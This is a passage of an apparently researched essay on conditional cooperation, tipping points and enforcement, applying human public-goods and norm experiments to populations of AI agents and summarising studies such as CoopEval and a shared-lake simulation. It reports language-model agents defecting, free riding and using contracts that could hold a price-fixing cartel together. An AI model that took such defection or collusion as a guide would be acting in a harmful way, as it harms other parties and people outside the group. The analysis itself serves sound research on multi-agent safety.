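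That explanation gives free riders a larger role than Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations do. Both can be right, since partial matching and free riders each reduce contributions, and together they reduce them more than either does alone. But partial matching cannot easily explain why cooperation held steady for ten rounds in Gächter and Thöni's most cooperative groups. The members of those groups had been selected for unusual generosity, and they stayed together, so they could gain by keeping their partners' goodwill. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, which removed most of that incentive.

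*One bad apple?* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2014), the published version of the bad-apple study, provides the most direct evidence on the effect of adding free riders one at a time. The researchers used the strategy method to identify selfish people and conditional cooperators, then assigned them to groups. According to the draft, each group had three members, of whom none, one, two or all three were selfish, and played 15 rounds. Groups with more selfish members fell further short of the best joint outcome, partly because the selfish members contributed less and partly because they led the conditional cooperators to contribute less. The effect on conditional cooperators grew with the number of selfish members. Telling people which types were in their group did not change these results.

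The second effect is the one that matters for conditional cooperation, but it is less certain than the first. The 2009 draft instead attributed the decline to conditional cooperators disappointing one another, and reported that contributions fell even in groups without selfish members. But the published finding agrees with a wider literature. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, surveyed 62 papers and found that cooperators were highly sensitive to free riders, whether people had chosen their groups or the experimenter had assigned them.

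Cooperative group members can raise others' contributions in the same way. In *Suckers or saviors?* (2008), a set of four studies, people contributed more and cooperated more often when their group included someone who contributed in every round. These consistent contributors apparently lost nothing by it and often gained. In the set-up described in Kellogg Insight's *Consistent Contributors*, four people received 60 cents each, and anyone who put this into the group account earned 40 cents for every member. In the first observations the consistent contributors emerged on their own, so some of them may have been consistent because their groups were already cooperative, rather than having made their groups cooperative.

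The simplified model does allow for such an effect. If the fourth player always contributes 20 tokens and the other three contribute 90% of what they see others contribute, their contributions fall to 15 tokens and stay there. Without the unconditional cooperator, contributions would keep falling towards zero.

Groups can also differ in how much they cooperate without differing in how strongly their members respond to each other. In the four experiments of *Sustaining cooperation through self-sorting*, people could join groups that had committed in advance to charity. Those who preferred the charity groups offered more on average in their contribution tables, but their offers rose no more steeply as others gave more. Most people in both kinds of group were conditional cooperators. The charity groups seem to have sustained cooperation because they started with more generous members, who then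 led the rest to contribute more. A high level of cooperation in a group therefore doesn't show that its members would keep cooperating among free riders.

### Are conditional cooperators confused?

Some researchers doubt that most of these people are cooperating at all. A person who misunderstands the payoffs may believe that contributing is profitable, or may copy others who seem to know what they are doing. This explanation also predicts that contributions will fall, but because people learn from experience that keeping their tokens earns them more, rather than because other players disappoint them.

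Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested the two explanations in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, with 616 participants. They varied whether people could see their own earnings and whether they could see their groupmates' contributions. Contributions fell most when people saw their earnings, whether or not they also saw what their groupmates contributed. If conditional cooperation drove the decline, seeing the groupmates' contributions should have had the larger effect.

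Seeing their earnings made a difference even to people who already knew what the others had contributed, and inferring contributions from earnings cannot explain that difference. It could explain the decline among people who saw only their earnings, because a person who understands the payoffs can work out the others' total contribution from their own earnings.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had people play with computerised groupmates. A computer has no use for the money, so matching its contributions cannot be a way of treating it fairly. The researchers attributed most participants' play to confusion about the payoffs, and more than half of participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves. Many also gave wrong answers when the researchers asked about the payoffs directly. Some people may have treated the computer as they would a person out of habit,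 but that would hardly explain the wrong answers.

Defenders of conditional cooperation point to the control questions, which everybody in the Zurich experiments had to answer correctly. Researchers disagree about how well passing such questions shows that participants understood the game. Wang and colleagues required participants to pass a similar quiz, then measured their understanding and found that only 2.5% in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of participants in the second study wrongly answered another comprehension question, which Burton-Chellew and his co-authors had used earlier. Participants grouped with computers also still contributed more when the computers contributed more.

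Estimates of confusion therefore range from a few percent to about three quarters, depending on the question asked. Asking people whether they understood does not settle how many were confused, because people who misunderstand a game often do not know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results.

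Behavioural evidence is harder to explain away as confusion. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation recovered after the game restarted, although the players had already had time to learn that free riding pays. Gächter and Thöni argue that confusion would not easily predict the effects of group composition. When they sorted people by contribution, most members of the top groups were still giving everything in the tenth round. If sorting had merely grouped together people who gave the most because they misread the payoffs, those groups should have contributed less as they learned.

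Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, applied the strategy method to games with different payoffs. They identified about a quarter of participants as strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others only when this made the group better off overall. Someone who merely copied the numbers in the table would have matched either way, so at least this quarter seems to have understood the game. The usual figure of 50% to 55% for conditional cooperators probably includes many people who did not understand it.

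People who contribute because others do can continue for as long as the others do, but people who contribute by mistake will stop when they understand the payoffs, even if everyone else in the group contributes. An AI agent that had misread its incentives would also stop once it understood them. A short test among copies of an agent would show full cooperation whether the agent was cooperating because the others did or by mistake.

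## The view that a whole population can tip

In a group of four, one free rider may not affect the other three contributors, while a second makes the remaining two stop. In a population like this, most small changes in membership have no effect, but a single small change can alter almost everyone's conduct. Committed agents keep to one behaviour whatever the others do, and the tipping point is the share of committed agents above which everyone else switches to it.

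Conditional cooperation does not always produce tipping. When people match each other as weakly as they did in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, contributions drift to the same low level wherever they start. Tipping requires a stronger response over at least part of the range, so that a small rise in bad conduct causes a larger one. A group can respond this strongly when its members each switch abruptly but at different points.

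### Granovetter's crowds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. The paper's main example is a riot, where each person is less likely to be arrested as more people join.

Imagine 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but one rioter is not enough for anybody else to join. The riot ends there, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

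Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's dispositions from what their group does. Predicting a group's behavior from its members' average disposition is just as risky, because a researcher who tested all 100 people individually and reported only the mean could not tell the two crowds apart.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who are acting at step t. Then

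r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. There may be several such points, as the review *Modelling social norms* notes, and the population can then settle at different levels depending on where it starts. The points can also vanish suddenly. Granovetter considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the curve increases, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold is still 25.

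Copies of one agent may all have the same threshold. Suppose each copy breaks a rule as soon as it sees one other agent break it. No copy goes first, so a test of the copies alone finds no violations. The test would give the same result if each copy held out until half the population had broken the rule. Adding a single rule-breaker from another developer would lead every copy in the first population to break the rule, but none in the second. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, use a similar example of a group in which everyone is eager to act but nobody will start.

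Chance also affects whether a population tips. Granovetter imagined a large city with evenly spread thresholds and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city riot on a large scale. If agents had thresholds like these, good behavior in one mixed population would be weak evidence of how the next would behave.

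Macy and Evtushenko found that this unpredictability depends on people following their thresholds exactly. They simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread, and only a quarter of the crowds tipped. When the simulated people made mistakes about 3% of the time on average, all the crowds tipped within about 25 steps, because someone who joined by accident could fill a gap in the thresholds. Crowds of ten stayed hard to predict, and many experiments on AI agents use groups of that size or smaller.

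Mistakes can also start a cascade, even if no agent would start one deliberately. If agents occasionally lapse, a long test with many copies is more likely to reveal a low tipping threshold than a short test with a few.

### A committed minority

Experiments on tipping usually plant people who never change their behaviour. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met a random partner, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not (Centola, Becker and colleagues, *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). People then saw the name their partner had chosen, but they did not know who the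 partner was or how large the group was.

Once a group had settled on a name, the planted participants all began to use a different one and kept to it. In the five groups where they made up 21% or less, only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

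A quarter is enough because people judge by a small sample, even though the new name only pays better than the old one when more than half of the population uses it. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of choices by assuming that people use the name they have met most often in about their last 12 encounters. If 25% of the population uses the new name, the chance that it makes up at least seven of someone's last 12 encounters is 1.4%, and the chance of a six-six tie is 4%. A few people therefore switch by chance, which makes the new name more common, so more people meet it often enough to switch. In simulations of large populations, this process stalled when the committed share was below about 24.2% and ran to completion when it was above.

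The critical share depends on memory and payoffs. In the simulations, it was just over 10% when people remembered four encounters and about 40% when they remembered 100. If one name pays twice as much, it is the better choice once it appears in more than a third of remembered encounters, and a committed minority of less than 10% could establish it. Centola and colleagues therefore do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. Developers decide how much an agent remembers, so if agents followed the same rule, populations of agents running the same model could tip at different shares in two products.

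### Why estimates vary so widely

Published estimates of the critical share run from 0.3% to 40%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) attributes much of this range to how readily people give up an old convention. In the paper's version of the naming game, each agent can know two names at once. When a group could agree on a name, its members drop the other name with probability β and otherwise keep both.

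Up to a point, reluctant agents are easier to convert. With β at 1, an agent that has picked up the new name forgets it as soon as it agrees with someone on the old one. With a lower β, it keeps both and sometimes passes the new one on, while the committed agents never spread the old one. Iacopini and colleagues simulated this on the recorded contacts of 327 people in a French high school. With β at 1, the new name stayed confined to a small minority. With β at 0.336, a single committed person, 0.3% of the population, converted everyone in 95% of runs. When β was lower still, the two names coexisted.

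The size of the groups in which agents talked also mattered, with committed minorities doing better in very small or very large groups than in medium-sized ones. These results come from a single theoretical model, and the researchers propose experiments with people as the next step.

Estimates also vary because tipping can take a long time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents that move around a network and other agents that copy the majority of their past and present neighbours. In most set-ups the committed agents eventually converted everyone, so their number mainly affected how long it took. Even in the model that Centola and colleagues used, a minority below the tipping point would win if it had unlimited time, though the old name survives for very long periods. A minority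 that fails in an experiment might therefore have succeeded with more time. Shymanski and colleagues also cite evidence that committed minorities can tip populations of language models.

### Predicting a tipping point from incentives

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tried to predict tipping points among 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, every student met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, at random moments, one student after another began to earn more from green, until everyone did. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, and a student's penalty was larger if more of the group had chosen the other colour.

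Let b be what a person gains by choosing green, p the largest possible penalty and q the share of others who choose green. Suppose the penalty grows in proportion to the share choosing the other colour. Someone who chooses green then has a 1 − q chance of meeting a blue partner and pays p(1 − q) each time, an average of p(1 − q)². Someone who chooses blue pays pq² on average. The difference is p(1 − 2q), so green pays better once

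q > 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

This is the threshold for people who expect no influence on others. People who think their example will speed up the change have lower thresholds, and some will go first. In simulations, change almost always happened when the formula gave a value below 35% and quickly became unlikely above it. The experiment agreed:

| Threshold from the formula | b/p | Groups that switched to green |
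|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.54 | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | 0.14 | 0 of 6 |
| 40% on average, with penalties set by participants | about 0.2 | 1 of 6 |

The model predicted the outcome correctly in 23 of these 24 groups. This was easier than it sounds, because 18 of the groups faced one of only three thresholds. Any rule with a cut-off between 30% and 43% would have done as well on those 18.

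Groups could stay with a norm that nearly everyone would have been better off without. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, written by the same researchers, reports that in groups with a 43% threshold, the share choosing green never passed 20%. People who set the penalties themselves made matters worse by raising them over time, apparently to avoid the costs of a transition. But even with the threshold still at 43%, most groups switched after a poll in which people could state which colour they preferred.

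The researchers chose the payoffs, so they knew b and p exactly. To make the same prediction for a population of AI agents, a developer would have to know what other companies' agents gain and lose by behaving differently from the rest, and how much weight they give those gains and losses.

### How bad examples weaken a norm

In the naming game, people follow the majority only to match their partners. Many rules of good conduct also involve approval. Cristina Bicchieri, whose account of norms Andreoni and colleagues adopt, calls a pattern of behaviour a social norm if people prefer to follow it on condition that they expect most others to follow it and think most others believe people ought to. A naming convention only requires people to expect others to use the name, since nobody has to think that one name is morally better than another.

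Seeing a violation could weaken either expectation. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues studied this with 842 students in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (2022). Each student had 100 tokens, worth $10, and so did a charity the student had picked. The student could give tokens to the charity, take tokens from it or do neither. Participants in separate surveys had rated taking as the least appropriate choice. Even so, 42% to 45% of the students took tokens in the first round, before they saw what others did.

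The students then made 19 more decisions in groups of two or four. No student's choice affected another's earnings, so nobody could gain by influencing the others or lose because of what they did. Among students who learned nothing about their group, the amount going to the charity fell by an average of 4.9 tokens from the first round, a change small enough to be due to chance. Among those who saw the others' decisions, it fell by 21.9 tokens. For every token the others had taken on average, a student gave about 0.24 tokens less in the next round, but seeing others give made no detectable difference.

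People thus seem to copy bad examples more readily than good ones, perhaps because copying a bad example also saves them money. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues reported in *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (2020), an earlier version of the study, that compliance fell because people's beliefs about the norm changed. The decline occurred mainly among people who had obeyed the norm at first.

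The amount going to the charity fell less when students had a hint of how similar they were to each other. Some students also learned whether the others in their group had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. In these groups, the amount fell by only 7.5 tokens, and students responded to others' giving about as strongly as to their taking. But the experiment had no version with a meaningless label, so any additional information might have had the same effect.

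*Contagion of Pro- and Anti-Social Behavior among Peers* (Dimant, 2020) found the same asymmetry but the opposite effect of similarity. People could give money to a charity or take money from it. They then saw the choice of one other person, who had given or taken everything, and could revise their own. Taking spread more than giving. Learning that the other person had given similar answers to 25 questions from a dating website strengthened the spread of taking more than the spread of giving.

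The experiments differ in several ways. For example, Dimant's participants saw one extreme example and revised their choice once, while the students in the other experiment watched their group for 19 rounds. So it is unclear whether similarity protects good conduct. Copies of one model are about as similar as agents can be, but even if models respond to similarity as people do, these results do not show whether copies would help one another behave well or misbehave together.

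Neither experiment shows tipping. A response of 0.24 tokens for each token taken is too weak for a small lapse to grow from round to round, so it implies a gradual decline that levels off. However, the analysis fitted straight lines to the students' responses, so it could have missed a sudden switch by individual students.

### Conventions and social dilemmas

The best evidence for tipping comes from coordination problems, in which following the majority pays. Free riding in a public goods game has a different pay structure. The table shows what a person gains by switching to the new name in Centola and colleagues' experiment, and by switching from contributing to free riding in the public goods game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4:

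| Share of others who have switched | Gain from the new name | Gain from free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 cents | 12 tokens |
| 25% | −10 cents | 12 tokens |
| 50% | 0 | 12 tokens |
| 75% | 10 cents | 12 tokens |
| 100% | 20 cents | 12 tokens |

The old name is stable because anyone who abandons it early loses money. Contributing isn't protected in this way. Agents that care only about their own payoff in a single round will free ride even without a committed minority to lead them, and they have no reason to contribute however many committed contributors there are. The 25% figure is therefore not a safety margin for cooperation, since a population with 20% free riders may already be losing its contributors one by one.

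Tipping can still occur in a social dilemma if something other than the immediate payoff keeps agents contributing. Suppose agents dislike free riding on contributors, and this dislike is worth 20 tokens when all the others contribute and proportionally less when fewer do. An agent then gives up 12 tokens to contribute only if more than 60% of the others contribute. In a group of four with one free rider, each contributor sees two of the other three contributing, or 67%, and keeps contributing. With a second free rider, each remaining contributor sees only one of the other three contributing, or 33%, and stops. If the strength of the dislike varies between agents, so do their thresholds, as in Granovetter's crowd.

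Repetition can also create a tipping point. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where another round follows with probability δ, let agents meet random partners and stay with them until the game ends. A share x of the partners cooperate until the other player defects, and the rest always defect. With a cooperative partner, the totals are still 2/(1 − δ) for cooperating and 3 + δ/(1 − δ) for always defecting. With a defector, an agent that cooperates until its partner defects earns δ/(1 − δ), and one that always defects earns 1/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays better on average if

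x > (1 − δ)/δ.

When δ is 0.6, cooperation does worse than defection once more than a third of partners are defectors. When δ is 0.9, that threshold rises to eight ninths. The tipping point here depends on how long agents expect to deal with one another, so it could differ between two populations with the same agents and the same payoffs per round.

The damage may also outlast its cause, an effect called hysteresis. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* finds this effect in a refined threshold model. Once a whole population uses a new name, removing the planted participants does not reverse the change, because everyone who remains still gains by using the same name as the rest. Similarly, people who stopped contributing because others stopped may not start again after the free riders leave, because they see nobody else contributing.

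Recovery is harder in the dilemma, though. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that the first people to change often lose by it, even when others share their reasons for changing. People who revive an old name lose money only until enough others join them, and then they gain by keeping to it. But people who start contributing again give up 12 tokens each round, and even after everyone has followed them, each could gain 12 tokens by stopping.

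## The view that incentives and enforcement decide

On this view, the three remaining contributors decide whether to contribute based on what they earn from it. In the public goods game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, each would gain 12 tokens by free riding, whatever the others do. If they contribute anyway, something beyond the round's payoffs must make it worthwhile, such as a fine or the prospect of losing the others' cooperation later. The agents' character and company therefore matter much less, on this view, than the rewards and penalties for their conduct.

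A fine makes free riding unprofitable if its expected cost is more than 12 tokens. If an outside authority catches free riders half the time, the fine has to be more than 24 tokens. The gain from free riding is the same however many others free ride, so a fine that works in a homogeneous group also works in a mixed one, as long as the authority catches free riders equally often in both.

Enforcement by the members themselves is more fragile. Suppose a group has four identical contributors, and each fines every free rider 5 tokens at no cost to itself. An agent that stopped contributing would gain 12 tokens and lose 15 in fines, so nobody stops. If one contributor is replaced by an agent that free rides whatever the penalty, each of the other three can be fined by only two agents. Free riding would still gain it 12 tokens but lose it only 10, so the fines no longer deter it, even though its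 preferences haven't changed.

### Cooperation backed by a threat

Agents can also penalise each other without fines, by refusing to cooperate in later rounds. Game theorists call the result behind this the folk theorem, because it was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Everyone cooperates in the first round.
2. Everyone keeps cooperating as long as nobody has defected.
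3. After any defection, everyone defects in every later round.

An agent that defects gains something once and loses something in every later round. Call the one-time gain G and the loss per round L. If another round always follows with probability δ, the expected loss is δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to Lδ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0 to 3, G and L both equal 1, so the threshold is again δ = 1/2.

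The threat is credible because carrying it out is in each agent's interest. An agent that keeps cooperating while all the others defect loses a point each round and gets nothing back. But for the same reason, universal defection is stable from the first round, however long the game is likely to last.

The folk theorem thus shows only that selfish agents can sustain cooperation. The same payoffs also allow defection, and which outcome occurs depends on what the agents expect of each other. Copies of one model will probably make the same first move, so if that model tends to start by cooperating, a test among copies may show only cooperation. Adding an agent from another maker that starts by defecting could lead the same group to defect.

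### Punishment among people

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added fines to the four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. If players cared only about money, none of them would pay to punish strangers, so the option should make no difference.

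Punishment raised contributions from about 19% of people's tokens to about 58% when groups changed every round, and from about 38% to about 85% when groups stayed together. These incentives existed only because some people were willing to pay to punish others. If every member of a group cares only about their own earnings, each will leave the punishing to someone else, so enforcement by peers partly depends on character, which proponents of this view play down.

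People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities and found that some people fined group members who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. Where this was common, the option to fine others increased cooperation little or not at all. A developer who lets agents penalise each other would therefore need to know whom other developers' agents will penalise.

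### Six models, four games and four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models respond to incentives in CoopEval, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They kept the models and games fixed and changed only the rules of interaction. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. They ran each pairing or group of models, including groups of copies, three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

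The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower-priced seller earns its price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both are at 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest another $4 with a second player, who quadruples the money and decides whether to share it.

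The researchers compared single games with four mechanisms, sets of rules intended to make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** The same agents play again and again and see what happened in the last three rounds. Another round follows with probability 0.8, which is enough for the threat of lost cooperation to work in all four games. The most demanding is the trust game, where δ has to be at least 0.625.
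- **Reputation:** Agents get new partners every round and see how each partner has recently played. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had played, and so on.
- **Mediation:** An agent can let a mediator choose its move by a rule that everyone knows. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, an agent gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone.
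- **Contracts:** Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating earns 2 whatever the other does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

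| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

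With no mechanism, the five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, though it free rode in about 80% of cases in the public goods game. Its cooperation accounts for most of the 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The rise from 0.07 to 0.80 is strong evidence that incentives matter, because the models and their instructions stayed the same. But incentives alone cannot explain the differences between mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four can make full cooperation stable among selfish agents, yet the averages ran from 0.23 to 0.80. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, while a reputation system requires each agent to predict a partner's next move from its history. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations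 mentioned uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other mechanism. The ranking could also change if the researchers implemented the mechanisms differently, for example by letting agents agree on how to judge a partner's record.

### How the models treated a partner's record

Under reputation, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, which penalized bad conduct. But they did not reward good conduct in the same way, since they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

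This pattern can spread defection to agents that have never met the original defector. Suppose A defects against one partner, and its next partner, B, sees this in A's record and defects against A. B's next partner, C, can see from the simple record that B defected, but not that B was punishing A for an earlier defection. If C then defects against B, C gets a bad record too. The fuller record has enough information to distinguish punishment from exploitation, but the models cooperated even less when they had it.

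The models' response to the length of the game also doesn't fit well with simple self-interest. A higher chance of future rounds (δ) makes a bad reputation more damaging, so if it has any effect, it should increase cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record, the score instead fell from 0.54 to 0.41 and then to 0.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9. With the fuller record, the score showed no steady trend, and under repetition it hardly depended on δ.

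Contracts brought the most cooperation, but they did not benefit all agents equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, while Claude averaged 0.56. An agent can score above 1 if the others pay it more than it pays them. In the public goods game, Claude earned only 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. That figure is imprecise because Claude's results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

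### Play among copies and play across models

An average over all pairings can hide the fact that some models cooperate with copies of themselves but not with other models. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests both kinds of pairing with four models. In its prisoner's dilemma, the models with at least 32 billion parameters cooperated 100% of the time, both with copies of themselves and with each other. A model with 8 billion parameters mostly defected, and every pairing that included it fell into mutual defection.

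The larger models' perfect record among copies therefore did not predict how they would act with the small model. According to the paper, a larger model's best response to a defector is to defect. This fits the incentive view, since cooperating with a partner that always defects brings no future benefit, but it fits conditional cooperation equally well. A known last round could separate the two explanations, because a selfish agent would defect in that round even against a cooperator, while a conditional cooperator would not.

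CoopEval makes a similar comparison with a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common over 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to them. Each model kept the payoffs it had earned in the experiments, and only its share of the population changed. With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99.

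The change was largest in the repeated public goods game. Gemini without reasoning scored 0.40 when all six models were equally common and almost exactly 1 in the final population. Its instructions, the payoffs and the chance of another round stayed the same, so the difference came from the other players.

In this game, the average score equals the share of agents that contribute, so only a third contributed in the equal mixture. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often free rode in the first round. When all six models are equally common, only one group in eight contains none of these three. If those groups had contributed in full, the other groups would have contributed only about 24% of the time, by a rough calculation. A developer who tested Gemini among cooperative models would have missed most of the harm that the free riders did.

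Contracts depended less than repetition on the mix of agents. In the public goods game, contracts scored 0.88 in the equal mixture and close to 1 after selection, while repetition scored 0.33 and 0.99. An agent that relies on a threat to withdraw cooperation needs partners that understand the threat and start by cooperating. With an enforceable contract, it only needs them to sign and to recognise which action then gives them the higher payoff.

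### Does instructed selfishness test good conduct?

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, so the results don't show how models behave by default. The agents defected in single games, where defecting is the way to maximise points. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, which let a model pursue only the goals its instructions entail, such an agent would have done nothing wrong. The instruction also favours the incentive view, because an agent told to care only about points will respond to points. When the researchers had another model classify the agents' reasoning, it found almost no mention of social norms or of fairness between players.

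Models with less selfish instructions can behave quite differently. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies for a cooperation game. Under most combinations of model and prompt, the neutral strategies earned close to 3 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation. So a model can write a mostly cooperative strategy without being told to be kind. But when players meet repeatedly, cooperating can also earn the most points, so cooperation in the neutral strategies may still be selfish.

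The same experiment shows that how much an agent loses by behaving badly can depend on the population. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies with the default prompt, aggressive ones earned less than half as much as cooperative ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude 4.6 wrote the strategies and then refined them, aggressive ones earned more than 90% as much as cooperative ones. Among these refined strategies, an agent that follows its incentives has much less reason to behave well.

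Tewolde defends the selfish instruction on practical grounds. Asking agents to be considerate helps when their makers and users agree to it, but the operator of an open platform cannot assume that every agent has been asked, or would still comply under strong pressure to earn more. This is a good reason to design platforms for selfish agents. The selfish instruction also makes CoopEval better evidence about the co-players a well-behaved agent might meet than about the well-behaved agent itself. A developer who has told an agent to keep a rule wants to know whether it will still keep the rule when doing so leaves it worse off, and none of the agents in CoopEval had such a rule.

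The mechanisms also support any conduct that benefits the players, whether or not it is good for anyone else. A contract that fines sellers for cutting prices would hold a cartel together. Tewolde therefore argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

### Ten villagers and a lake

In most of these games, the agents know the exact payoff of each action. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) left agents to discover the payoffs themselves. Ten agents play villagers who fish in a shared lake. In each round, each villager chooses how hard to fish, sees the others' effort and earnings, and may punish one other villager by reducing their payoff. The villagers then propose community rules and vote on them.

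A villager's catch grows with its effort and with the number of fish in the lake, which can hold 300. The fish population can regrow by at most 15 a round in a harsh environment and 45 in a rich one. Villagers must eat a fixed amount each round and die if their payoff falls below zero. A run ends when no fish are left, when the first villager dies, or after 50 rounds.

The researchers gave each villager a short personal strategy to start with, so that each group began as altruistic, selfish or an even mixture. An altruistic villager might aim to preserve the lake for future generations, and a selfish one to take as much as possible before others do. All ten villagers in a group ran on the same model. The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs for each combination of model, starting mixture and environment.

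In the rich environment, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, and the starting mixture explained 2%. Groups on DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than those on every other model and often reached the 50-round limit, while groups on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually ended after about 30 rounds. In the harsh environment, the model explained 6% and the mixture 2%, too little to rule out chance. On the larger models, altruistic groups there lasted longer than other groups, but groups on the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting mixture.

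These results seem to favour the view that conduct belongs to the model. But changing the starting mixture changed the villagers' own instructions as well as their neighbours', so the comparison doesn't show how a villager with fixed instructions responds to different neighbours. Survival is also an imperfect measure of good conduct. In the rich environment, some altruistic groups on smaller models starved because they caught too little, and selfish groups on the same models tended to last longer.

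The evidence on punishment comes from a separate simulation with agents that followed fixed mathematical rules. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off after 15 rounds, these agents' cooperation collapsed and the fish ran out sooner. The researchers never switched punishment off for the language models, so the experiment does not show whether fear of punishment restrained them. Under the listed settings, agents also gave up nothing to punish others, whereas punishment in people was surprising because it required a sacrifice. The paper describes the altruistic rule-based agents as more willing to punish, but lists a punishment probability of at most 10% for them and 40% to 50% for the selfish ones.

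For three of the language models, the researchers removed one or both of the other two influences, voting on a shared rule and learning from more successful villagers. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from others lasted 18, and those that could only vote lasted 27. Selfish groups did especially well with voting alone, lasting 38 rounds, perhaps because their members could no longer imitate whoever had just caught the most fish. But voting alone worked much better for two of the models, whose groups lasted 32 rounds, than for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted 17.

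## Do language models follow the conduct of those around them?

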